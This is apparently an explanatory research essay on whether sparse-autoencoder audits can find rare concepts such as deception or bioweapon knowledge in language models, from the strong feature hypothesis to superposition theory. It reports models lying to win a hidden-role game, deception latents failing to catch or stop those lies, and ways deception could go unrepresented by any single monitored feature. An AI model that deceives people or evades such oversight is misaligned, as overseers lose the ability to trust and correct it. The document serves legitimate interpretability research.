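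Researchers can't measure how often a latent misses a model's unspoken awareness of a test unless they have labels showing when the model was aware. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), no earlier method could label each case in which a model recognised a test while also keeping the model from saying so. Silent deception presents the same obstacle. The comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5's versions found no latents for deception or secrecy. Anthropic took this as mild evidence that the model wasn't strategically deceiving its testers, but said its experiments could not rule out such deception.

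Real examples of strategic deception are also scarce. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that monitoring had found no long-horizon strategic deception. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Researchers could use these simple falsehoods to test a deception latent, but a latent that activates on them might still not activate on a plan that unfolds over weeks.

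### Finding detailed technical knowledge

The view is weakest for technical knowledge. An auditor who finds a latent for biological weapons learns little about whether the model could help someone make one. The latent that Templeton and colleagues highlighted fires on discussion of the threat such weapons pose, which is common in journalism and policy writing. A model trained only on newspapers could have the same latent as one trained on the technical literature.

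The May 2024 appendix on Claude 3 Sonnet lists at least eight latents for biological weapons or dangerous pathogens in the largest dictionary, including two for modifying viruses to make them more harmful. Yet Anthropic's later search of the same dictionary found few latents specific to bioweapons. One possible explanation is that the listed latents respond to general discussion and are much less useful for recognising technical questions. If so, only the general subject was common enough for the dictionary to capture.

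Technical knowledge also consists of many separate facts, so an SAE's dictionary may contain a clue to it while missing most of it. Suppose that a procedure depends on 20 facts, each with an independent 5% chance of having its own latent. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, but on average only one of the 20 would have a latent. The auditor could not tell from this whether the model knew the other 19, and the one fact might look harmless by itself. An SAE also decomposes only the activations the model produces on a particular text, so even a perfect latent for a piece of knowledge will stay inactive unless a prompt brings that knowledge out.

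Training an SAE on text about dangerous subjects can produce many more latents for them. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions and answers about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. They regard safety concepts as low-frequency, and they described 1,758 latents related to these four subjects. This total doesn't show that an SAE trained on ordinary text would contain the same latents.

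The total is also a poor measure of how much the model has learned, because it depends on how many latents can be active at once. Weng and colleagues varied only this limit, using the same layer of the same model and keeping the dictionary at 20,480 latents. They found 366 safety-related latents when the limit was 20, 1,160 at 200, 264 at 1,000, and none at 2,000.

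## The view that there is no single feature to find

Weng and colleagues' count may have depended so heavily on one SAE setting because some settings work badly, or because the model has no fixed list of features to count. On the second view, a model can deceive people without having a single direction in its activations that represents deception. Auditors looking for that direction would then be looking for the wrong thing, and neither a larger dictionary nor better training text would fix that.

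### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for this view in a personal essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions. He questions the strong hypothesis that networks represent everything this way, and that each direction has a single meaning that a person could understand on its own.

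If the strong hypothesis is true, a long enough list of features completely describes a network. An auditor could then check whether anything on the list is dangerous, a strategy researchers call enumerative safety. If the hypothesis is false, an auditor could check every feature, find nothing wrong, and still miss something. Smith therefore thinks searching for features may work well for showing that a model has a worrying representation, but not for guaranteeing that it has none.

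Olah's dark matter argument also depends on the strong hypothesis. As Smith points out, Claude's knowledge of small coffee shops implies that it has features for them only if a network can't store knowledge any other way.

Even a network that computes entirely with directions might have some directions that people can't interpret. When a computer program repeats a step, it often counts the repetitions, and this count need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model had a direction for such a count, researchers who tried to label it by looking at the texts that activate it would probably not be able to make sense of it.

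### Latents that reflect the dictionary

Smith gives the example of a network that represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A large enough SAE could learn nine latents, one for each combination, instead of the six features the network uses.

The standard training penalty favors latents for combinations, such as red circle, over latents for single features. Suppose each of the six features has a direction of length 1, at right angles to the others. Rebuilding a red circle from a red latent and a circle latent incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single red-circle latent points along the diagonal, which has length √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so an SAE with room for nine latents should learn the combinations.

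An online discussion of SAEs included a thought experiment about a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its next thirty layers draw from those numbers. An SAE trained on the later layers might well find latents for giraffes and elephants, and a larger one might find a latent for fat giraffes. But the later layers do not use the concept of a giraffe. Given the right fifty numbers, they would draw a unicorn even if the training data contained no unicorns.

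An auditor could never finish listing the animals this network can draw. Even if each number had only two settings, there would be 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. A larger dictionary would have latents for more of these animals but would be no better at identifying the fifty numbers. Steering wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because adding the giraffe direction would set all fifty numbers to giraffe-like values and the network would draw a giraffe.

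The giraffe latent would still detect giraffes well. The danger for an auditor is a new combination of familiar parts, like a unicorn. If a model represents deception through general variables, such as what the listener believes and what the speaker wants, it could combine them into a kind of deception that no SAE has had the examples to learn.

Unlike this network, language models do thousands of unrelated tasks, but only a few at a time. They don't have enough dimensions to give animal size, Latin grammar and computer code their own, so they reuse them. The variables for any one task are therefore rarely active, which makes them easier for an SAE to find. A small dictionary may also do better using fifty latents for general variables than a thousand for particular animals. These points weaken the objection but don't remove it, because the penalty still favours combinations and a larger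 dictionary has more room for them.

### Deception without a deception feature

Smith borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a number. It represents something tacitly if its behaviour fits that thing although no part stands for it. A chess program might look up the rule for how knights move, or it might use heuristics that produce only legal knight moves without storing the rule anywhere. DeepMind's AlphaZero might choose a move because a search through hundreds of continuations favoured it. The system would represent the chosen move explicitly, but its reasons might not be stored anywhere an inspector could read them.

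Goals can be tacit too. Many animals behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but this is the combined effect of many separate behaviours. Similarly, a model might mislead users because it tends to agree with them, leave out bad news and sound too certain. Each habit could have its own feature without any of those features representing deception.

The view that there is no single feature to find is less plausible for deception that takes planning. To keep a lie consistent over a long conversation, a model has to keep track of both the truth and what it has told the user, which it probably can't do without representing both. Even then, it might not have a separate feature for the fact that the two differ.

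In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong", and that far fewer researchers now held the strong hypothesis. Smith had come to think one objection was probably always fatal to it. If a network recognises Arabic by activating an Arabic feature, researchers still have to explain how the network determines when to activate it. A feature that responds to the Arabic alphabet is very different from one that also tracks grammar, though both could have the same label. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants features to explain how a network works, but it matters less to an auditor who only needs to detect a dangerous concept reliably.

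### Features with more than one dimension

Some features can't be represented by a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for irreducible features, roughly those that can't be split into smaller features that vary independently or are never active together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in one circle and the months in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

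If the days are evenly spaced, day $k$ is at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

and moving forward two days means rotating by two sevenths of a turn. A single direction isn't enough for this. Along the direction for Wednesday, for example, Tuesday and Thursday both have a reading of 0.62, so the reading can't tell them apart.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can capture such a shape. It can use a small group of latents that together span the whole shape, or many latents that each cover a small region of it. Either way, no single latent represents the whole concept. If deception were represented this way, an auditor might find separate latents for flattery and for lies of omission, or a few latents that made sense only in combination.

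Olah responded in July 2024, in another note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features. He considers it more important that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes only its intensity. Each point on the circle then defines a ray from the centre, and moving outwards along it means more of the same thing. Linear probes would still work, because someone who decides in advance to look for Wednesday can still find a direction for it. But nobody could list all the rays, because a continuous circle has infinitely many and none is more fundamental than the others.

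Olah suggested that if a model represented midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be evidence of continuity. Engels and colleagues had reported that the circles do represent time as continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, studied mainly Llama 3.1 8B and found something more like seven separate states. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. When the researchers pushed the activation halfway towards the next day, the time the model predicted for an event changed by less than two minutes. Pushes of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

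The researchers also tried prompts that left the day uncertain, such as one about a flight that usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday. The activation moved towards the centre along one day's ray instead of round towards the other day. Under Olah's definition, we would expect this if the model were representing a single day less strongly.

The days of the week, the best-known example of a continuous feature, may therefore be seven discrete features that share a plane, which an SAE could capture with seven latents. But discrete states were easy to find here because a week has only seven days, and the researchers left continuous concepts such as colour for later work. Deception varies in both degree and kind, so results about weekdays are weak evidence of how a model represents it.

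### What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

If activations are a sum of features and an SAE has no latents for some of them, the missing features should show up in the part of the activations that it fails to rebuild. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark examined this error in 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They split it into two parts:

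$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

Here $x - \hat{x}$ is the error, and $B$ is the matrix that best predicts it from the activations $x$. They call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder, $r$, the nonlinear error. (They also allowed for a constant, which the formula leaves out.)

The researchers report, in summary, that a linear prediction accounts for about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its size. The results varied between SAEs, from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for its size. SAEs with larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as those with smaller ones.

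Missing features would produce linear error. When an SAE has no latent for a feature, that feature's contribution stays in the error, and multiplying $x$ by a matrix can approximately recover it. As expected, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, however, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes when the number of active latents was similar.

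The nonlinear error also looked less like a collection of missing features than the linear error did. When the researchers trained a new SAE on each, the one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Yet each part of the error affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so an auditor can't dismiss the nonlinear part as unimportant.

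Larger dictionaries may therefore never remove all of the error. The error depends on the SAE as well as the model, so it doesn't show that the model represents things in some other way. The SAE's reconstruction predicted half the variance in the nonlinear error. The model's activations also passed a test of the feature hypothesis. If they are sums of nearly perpendicular features, a linear probe should predict their squared length, and it did so almost perfectly.

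The experiment provides little evidence about any one rare concept. It used about 247,000 activations, and a concept that occurs once in a million tokens would be absent from a sample of that size about 78% of the time.

### The Secret Agenda experiments

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents labelled as deception activate when a model lies. The researchers adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players hide which side they are on. Each model read a transcript of earlier rounds and learned that it was the secret leader of the minority side. The other players then asked which side it was on. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them, and the model would win if the others elected it.

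All 38 models lied at least once, although each was tested in only 2 to 30 trials. The prompt told them to play ruthlessly to win, so the result shows that models will lie when a game rewards it, but not that they would lie without such encouragement.

The researchers examined some of these lies in Gemma 2 with a public SAE of about 16,000 automatically labelled latents. The latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the latents they expected to fire did so reliably, and it was labelled as secrecy in interactions.

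They then steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents from another SAE, chosen because their labels mentioned topics such as deception, scheming or identity. Turning a deception latent down to its minimum did not stop the model from lying about its side, although turning down a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three latents together sometimes prevented the lie but left the model barely coherent. Strengthening a latent labelled as people falling for deception or trickery made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

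A separate experiment used 149 prompts that tempted a Llama 70B model to trade on inside information. DeLeeuw and colleagues compared the activity of all the latents, rather than selecting some by label, between cases in which the model made the trade and cases in which it refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. They describe this as separating deceptive from compliant responses, but making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it. The latents that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", so the clusters may reflect only how much the text was about placing trades. The evidence is also limited to plots and group averages, which don't show how well a detector would do on new examples.

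The failure of the deception latents is what one would expect if deception had no single feature, but it has other possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The labels are wrong | A latent with some other label fires on lies but not on honest answers |
| The right latent is missing | Such a latent appears in a larger SAE, or in one trained on more lies |
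| Several features represent deception together | No single latent separates lies from honest answers, but a combination does |
| The model treats the lie as a move in a game | Latents for bluffing or role play fire here, but not when the model lies elsewhere |

The experiments can't distinguish between these, but labels are a known weak point. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, even the Golden Gate Bridge latent matches its label only when it is highly active, and most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. A latent labelled as deception could likewise respond mostly to something else.

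Anthropic's researchers also saw signs that broad topics such as brain science can be spread across several features, though they weren't sure that this explained all the passages their latents had missed.

Rarity isn't a complete explanation, because both dictionaries had latents labelled as deception. A latent for the speaker's own strategic lies could still have been missing, especially from the Gemma dictionary, which is about a sixtieth the size of the smallest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. Poor labels are a less convincing explanation for the steering results, because the researchers tried so many latents. But they mostly changed one latent at a time, which might not be enough if several features can each sustain a lie.

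### The case for atomic features

Smith's later review describes a more modest hypothesis as easier to defend. It keeps the idea that directions are the network's internal format but doesn't assume that each one means something to people. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turned a version of this into predictions that experiments could refute. They assume that a model represents a text $x$ as

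$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i(x)$ is its strength, and at most $K$ of the $M$ features are active at once. They proved that, if the features combine freely enough, no other dictionary can describe every text exactly with fewer than $K$ active features at a time. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ features would sometimes need at least $2K$ of them.

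The condition that features combine freely is crucial to Smith's example of coloured shapes. If every red circle is equally red and equally circular, a single red-circle latent can reproduce it exactly, and the theorem doesn't apply. But if the two strengths vary independently, one latent can't reproduce every ratio between them. Training then favours an SAE that learns the network's own six features.

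Peng and colleagues also proved that a dictionary too small for all the features should still recover the most common ones, provided that it allows a suitable number of active latents. The theorem guarantees recovery of feature $i$ when

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of texts on which the feature is active, $m$ is the dictionary size, and $C$ is a constant. $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares for all the features that are less common than the top $m$. It follows that many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one, and that dictionaries trained on different texts should have latents in common.

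The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across dictionaries trained on different texts, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that doesn't look for sparse features. The researchers also argue that ordinary features can produce curved shapes when their activity is correlated, and they recovered such shapes for dates and colours from small sets of latents.

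This makes it harder to dismiss latents as accidents of a particular dictionary, but they could still reflect the data more than the model. If an animal-drawing network receives many requests for giraffes, dictionaries of every size might contain a giraffe latent that the network never uses. Embedding models also don't hold conversations, so they can't be used to test whether a model has a feature for its own deception.

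If the theory is right, rarity is a problem again, because the guarantee favours common features. Suppose a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common feature is a hundredth as common as the first. The number of features a dictionary is guaranteed to recover then grows only with the square root of its size, so a dictionary a hundred times larger is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many. SAEs trained on simulated data recovered far more features than the guaranteed minimum, but in the embedding models, common features were still more likely than rare ones to persist as the dictionaries grew.

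## How much capacity an efficient code gives to a rare concept

Olah's dark matter argument depends on language models keeping features for things as rare as a single coffee shop. If networks drop such features, there is less dark matter to find, but an auditor has no feature to detect for those concepts. Since the 1950s, neuroscientists have worked on a version of this question through the theory of efficient coding, which describes how a system with limited resources should represent a world in which some things are far more common than others.

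### Code length

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays between an animal's senses and its brain recode their signals to use as few nerve impulses as possible on average, while losing little information. Common inputs should then trigger fewer impulses than rare ones. Suppose two nerve fibres, A and B, enter a relay and two others leave it. Both incoming fibres are silent 90% of the time, A fires alone 6% of the time, both fire 3% of the time, and B fires alone 1% of the time. The lossless code that uses the fewest impulses on average represents the most common input with silence, the rarest with an impulse in both outgoing fibres, and each of the other two with one impulse. The average falls from 0.13 impulses per instant to 0.11, even though the rarest input now takes two impulses instead of one.

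Information theory gives the ideal length of a message in bits. If an event has probability $p$, the code that is shortest on average spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on it:

| Probability of the event | Bits when it occurs | Bits it adds to the average message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.066 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 0.0013 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 0.00002 |

A rare concept can therefore be strong when it is active and still use almost none of the code's capacity on average. But encoding a rare concept badly also makes the code only slightly less efficient. If the designer wrongly assumed that the one-in-a-million event happened once in a billion messages, the event's code would be 10 bits too long, which would add less than 0.00001 bits to the average message.

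Barlow expected later stages of the brain to exploit this ordering. An animal that is learning what predicts a reward can't check every pattern of input. It could start with the patterns that cause few impulses, which are the common ones, and use no machinery to tell apart the vast number of patterns that cause many. A rare pattern might then produce a strong signal that later stages couldn't distinguish from the signals of other rare patterns.

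Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) concluded that the original hypothesis had put too much weight on compression, because the best code depends on its use. Twenty neurons that are each either on or off have about a million possible patterns, enough for a million concepts. But each neuron would be on in about half of the patterns, so no neuron would respond to one concept alone, and a count of one concept's occurrences would also include occurrences of others. In a simple model, counting a million concepts reliably takes roughly a million neurons. The miscounting is presumably worst for rare concepts, because their few real occurrences are mixed with many occurrences of other concepts.

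### The cost of activity

A population of on-off neurons can represent the most when each neuron is active half the time, but Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, showed that such codes are not generally the best once energy use is taken into account. The more energy a neuron uses when active, the less often it should be active.

For a neuron whose active state costs $r$ times as much as its silent state, the most information per unit of energy comes from being active a fraction $q$ of the time, where

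$$\frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-q)} = r$$

If $r$ is 100, $q$ is about 3.3%. The neuron then carries at most 0.21 bits at a time instead of 1, but uses about a twelfth of the energy.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated that one spike, or nerve impulse, in the human cortex uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. The cortex's energy supply allows an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or one every six seconds. If a strong signal is ten spikes in a fifth of a second, only about one neuron in 312 can be sending one at any moment. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, and Lennie's average rose to 0.94 spikes per second under a set that all lowered the energy needed per spike. An earlier energy budget by Attwell and Laughlin allowed up to about 15% of neurons to be active at once, according to Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary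 Sparse Codes*. Under all these estimates, limited energy favours codes with few active units, and recordings from brains are broadly consistent with this.

The case for giving a rare concept its own neuron is weaker, because a silent neuron still uses energy. By Lennie's figures, maintaining a human neuron's resting voltage for a day takes about 3,000 times as much energy as one burst of ten spikes. If a concept came up once a day, nearly all the energy its dedicated neuron used would go to maintaining that voltage. Sharing one neuron among several rare concepts would use less energy, provided the brain could still tell them apart.

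### Neurons along a scale

Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, worked out exactly how many neurons rare things should get in one simple case. A population of $N$ neurons represents a single quantity $s$, such as the pitch of a sound. Each neuron responds most to one value and less to values further away. The designer can choose how densely to pack the neurons at each point of the scale, $d(s)$, and how strongly they fire there, $g(s)$, subject to a limit on the total number of neurons and the average number of spikes. How precisely the population can tell nearby values apart depends on $d^2 g$. Maximising the information that the neurons carry then means maximising

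$$\int p(s)\,\log\left(d(s)^2\,g(s)\right)ds$$

where $p(s)$ is how common each value is.

Adding a few neurons to one part of the scale increases the information there in proportion to $p/d$, and removing them reduces it in the same proportion. Moving neurons can't help once $p/d$ is the same everywhere, so the best density is proportional to frequency, $d(s) = Np(s)$. The firing strength is the same for all neurons. The smallest difference the population can detect, called the discrimination threshold, is proportional to $1/p$. A value ten times rarer than another gets a tenth as many neurons and has a threshold ten times as large.

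The exponents depend on the goal. If the goal is to minimise average squared error, density is proportional to $p^{1/2}$ and the threshold to $p^{-1/4}$. Ganguli and Simoncelli also solved the problem for a family of goals with a parameter $\alpha$, which must be below 1/3:

$$d \propto p^{\frac{\alpha-1}{3\alpha-1}} \qquad \text{threshold} \propto p^{\frac{1}{3\alpha-1}}$$

Squared error is the case $\alpha = -1$, and more negative values punish large errors more severely. The choice makes an enormous difference to rare values. Compared with a common value, one that is 10,000 times rarer gets the following:

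| Goal | Density of neurons | Peak firing rate | Discrimination threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most information | 1/10,000 | The same | 10,000 times as large |
| Smallest average squared error ($\alpha=-1$) | 1/100 | 100 times as high | 10 times as large |
| Smallest average sixth power of the error ($\alpha=-3$) | 1/40 | 250 times as high | 2.5 times as large |

As $\alpha$ becomes more negative still, the threshold's exponent approaches zero, so the population resolves rare values nearly as finely as common ones. How coarsely an efficient code represents rare values therefore depends on how heavily its objective penalises occasional large errors.

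The result relies on an approximation to information that works best with many neurons or many spikes. It also assumes that the neurons' response ranges cover the whole scale with a fixed amount of overlap, so a rare value may share a neuron with a wide range of others but always has at least one that responds to it. *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli* (Yerxa, Kee and colleagues, 2020) extends the rule that density follows frequency to several quantities at once, under the same assumptions. These models are about telling nearby values apart on known scales, such as pitch. Deception isn't a point on such a scale, and an auditor needs to know whether it is present at all.

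In the information-maximising solution, each of the $N$ neurons covers $1/N$ of the probability, so a stretch of the scale that comes up less often than that gets less than one neuron. Similarly, in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept was likely to get its own latent at a frequency close to one divided by the number of live latents. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since those latents were trained to reconstruct a network's activations, not to maximise information about a scale.

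### Two features in one dimension

Unlike the neurons in that model, a neural network can leave a feature out completely. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, each feature is absent with some probability and otherwise has a value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error in recovering each feature, weighted by its importance $I$. When only one feature is present at full strength, the loss is

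$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\text{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b_i$ is an adjustable offset. The first sum falls when the network represents more features. The second is interference, and it rises when one feature sets off the reading for another. Interference between opposite directions costs nothing, because the ReLU removes negative readings.

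To see when a feature gets left out, Elhage and colleagues gave a network two features and only one dimension. It can represent just the first feature, just the second, or both in opposite directions. Let each be present with probability $p$, and let the first have importance 1 and the second importance $I$. With no offset in the case of opposite directions, the average losses are:

| Arrangement | Average loss |
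|---|---|
| First feature only | $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$ |
| Second feature only | $p/3 - p^2/4$ |
| Both, in opposite directions | $(1+I)\,p^2/6$ |

The third loss contains only $p^2$ because errors occur only when both features are present. Comparing the three shows that superposition is best when

$$\frac{2p}{4-5p} < I < \frac{4-5p}{2p}$$

The network should ignore the second feature below this range and dedicate the dimension to it above the range. The range is 0.67 to 1.5 if the features are present half the time, 0.057 to 17.5 at 10%, and 0.005 to 198 at 1%. If they are present more than four sevenths of the time, superposition is never best. Elhage and colleagues trained ten real networks at each setting and found similar regions, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes.

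In this experiment both features become rarer together, but an auditor is more interested in one rare feature among common ones. If the first feature is present with probability $p_1$ and the second with a much smaller probability $p_2$, the loss from superposition becomes $(1+I)p_1p_2/6$, and the loss from ignoring the second is about $Ip_2/3$. Both are proportional to $p_2$, so it cancels when we compare them, and the network should keep the second feature whenever $I$ is above $p_1/(2-p_1)$. If the first feature is present on 10% of inputs, that threshold is about 0.05, whether the second appears once in a hundred inputs or once in a million. Whether the network should keep the second feature therefore depends on how much that feature lowers the loss when it is present.

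Lack of room isn't much of an obstacle to rare features either. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, studied a version of the toy model in which each feature is either present or absent. They proved that if the features' directions are spread out evenly enough, a network with $d$ dimensions can usually identify exactly which of its $n$ features are present, as long as the average number present is no more than about $d/\log n$, up to a constant. If the number of features doubles from one billion to two billion and each becomes half as common, the average number present stays the same and $\log n$ rises by only about 3%. They assumed that all features are equally common, and they proved that a good arrangement exists, not that training will find it. They also describe earlier simulations with unequal frequencies, in which the more common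 features had the evenly spread directions.

### Dividing up the dimensions

With thousands of overlapping features, comparing arrangements one by one is hopeless. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated the problem as one of dividing a budget. They calculate the capacity of feature $i$, its share of one dimension, as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

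The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

When capacity is divided to minimize the loss, giving a little more to any feature that has a fraction of a dimension lowers the loss by the same amount. Otherwise, moving capacity from one such feature to another would lower the loss further. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity still lowers the loss by at least that amount when the feature has nearly a full one. It gets nothing if even the first small amount of capacity would lower the loss by less. This rule doesn't depend on the details of the network, provided that more capacity never raises the loss and every division of the total capacity is achievable.

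To get a formula, Scherlis and colleagues chose a network that they could solve exactly. Its task is to compute a single number,

$$y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$$

from more features than it has neurons. The features $x_i$ are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The importance $v_i$ is how much the square of feature $i$ counts towards the answer. The features also share a kurtosis $k$, which here is the average of $x_i^4$. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and much higher for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large.

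If $n_i$ is the squared length of the feature's direction, the average loss is

$$(k-1)\sum_i (n_i-v_i)^2 + 2\sum_i n_i^2\left(\frac{1}{C_i}-1\right)$$

The first part is the error from representing features too weakly or too strongly. The second is interference, which vanishes for a feature with a dimension to itself. For a given capacity, the length that minimises the loss is

$$n_i = \frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{(k-3)+2/C_i}$$

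and the benefit of a little more capacity is $2(n_i/C_i)^2$. At the optimum, this benefit is equal for all features that share dimensions, so $n_i/C_i$ must equal some common value $\lambda$. Substituting and solving for capacity gives

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The value of $\lambda$ is whatever makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, so it rises as dimensions become scarcer.

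With $k = 101$ and $\lambda = 1$, the formula reduces to $(100v_i - 2)/98$:

| Importance $v$ | Capacity, in dimensions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | Ignored |
| 0.02 | 0 | On the boundary of being ignored |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | Shares dimensions |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | Shares dimensions |
| 1 | 1 | Has a full dimension |
| 5 | 1 | Has a full dimension |

The formula applies only if $k$ is above 3. At or below 3, the network should give whole dimensions to the most important features and ignore the rest.

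Scherlis and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks with other activation functions, including ReLU, but the exact boundaries depend on the network's design. When they represented six features in three dimensions using the networks of Elhage and colleagues, a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. In Scherlis and colleagues' own networks, such a feature always got a full dimension. The formula therefore helps explain what affects capacity, but it isn't reliable for predicting the capacity of a particular feature in a language model.

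### How rarity changes the result

The ignored features in the table are as common as the others but matter less, so the table doesn't show that rare concepts have a low $v$ and get ignored. The model fixes the variance of every feature at 1, so a feature that is seldom present must be large when it is. If it is present with probability $p$, its typical size is $1/\sqrt{p}$, and its kurtosis is proportional to $1/p$. A kurtosis of 101 describes features that are present on 1% to 3% of inputs, depending on how their size varies.

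A concept that comes up once in a million inputs needs a different value of $k$. The derivation still works if each feature has its own kurtosis. Suppose a feature is equally likely to be positive or negative but always has the same size when present, so its kurtosis is $1/p$, and suppose it adds a fixed amount $w$ to the answer on each occasion. Then $v = wp$, and for small $p$ the formula becomes approximately

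$$C = p\left(\frac{w}{\lambda}-2\right)$$

Capacity is now proportional to frequency, but as with two features in one dimension, rarity alone isn't a reason to leave a feature out. The network should ignore the feature only if $w$ is below $2\lambda$.

Suppose a layer has 4,000 dimensions and 200 features are present on an average input, all with the same $w$ and none present on more than 5% of inputs. The capacities must add up to 4,000, so $C = 20p$. Each feature gets a share of the dimensions in proportion to how common it is, just as each value on Ganguli and Simoncelli's scale gets a share of the neurons. A feature present on 1% of inputs gets 0.2 of a dimension, and one present on one in a million inputs gets 0.00002.

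A feature with so little capacity can still be detected when it is present, because capacity is an average over all inputs. Scherlis and colleagues show that capacity equals the squared correlation between a feature and the reading along its direction. Across all inputs, the reading for the one-in-a-million feature is almost entirely interference from other features. When the feature is present, though, it has a size of 1,000 against interference with a standard deviation of about 224, so it stands out by about 4.5 standard deviations, much as the more common feature does.

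The difficulty is false alarms. If the interference follows a bell curve, it will be at least that large on about 8 inputs in a million. A detector with its threshold at that level would catch about half of the feature's occurrences, or one in every two million inputs, and would raise about 16 false alarms for each one it caught. A detector for the more common feature would raise almost no false alarms relative to its thousands of true detections. An auditor could therefore have the correct direction for a rare concept and still find that most alarms were false, even if no other concept in the network resembled it.

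These calculations describe the best possible network, which training may not produce. Leaving out a feature adds roughly $w^2p$ to the loss, so the training pressure to include the one-in-a-million feature is 10,000 times weaker than for one present on 1% of inputs. A network might train on so few examples that it never learns the feature properly. SAEs have the same problem with rare features. The theory gives Olah's argument some support, because it removes one reason to expect a network to drop very rare features, but it can't show that language models have learned them.

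### From toy networks to language models

The toy models assume that features occur independently. In real text, dangerous concepts appear alongside related ones. A passage about altering a virus is also likely to mention laboratories, disease and secrecy. Features that often occur together interfere with each other more often, so keeping their directions apart does more to reduce the network's error. But a separate feature for a concept does less to reduce error if other features already predict the concept well. Correlations could therefore give a rare concept either more capacity than the formula predicts or none.

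The formula also applies to a single layer, while language models have many. Each layer has its own dimensions to divide up, and a concept that matters to the loss in one layer may not matter in another. A model might work out in its middle layers that a character is lying, use this to choose the next word, and keep no trace of it near the output. An auditor who looked only at the later layers would miss it.

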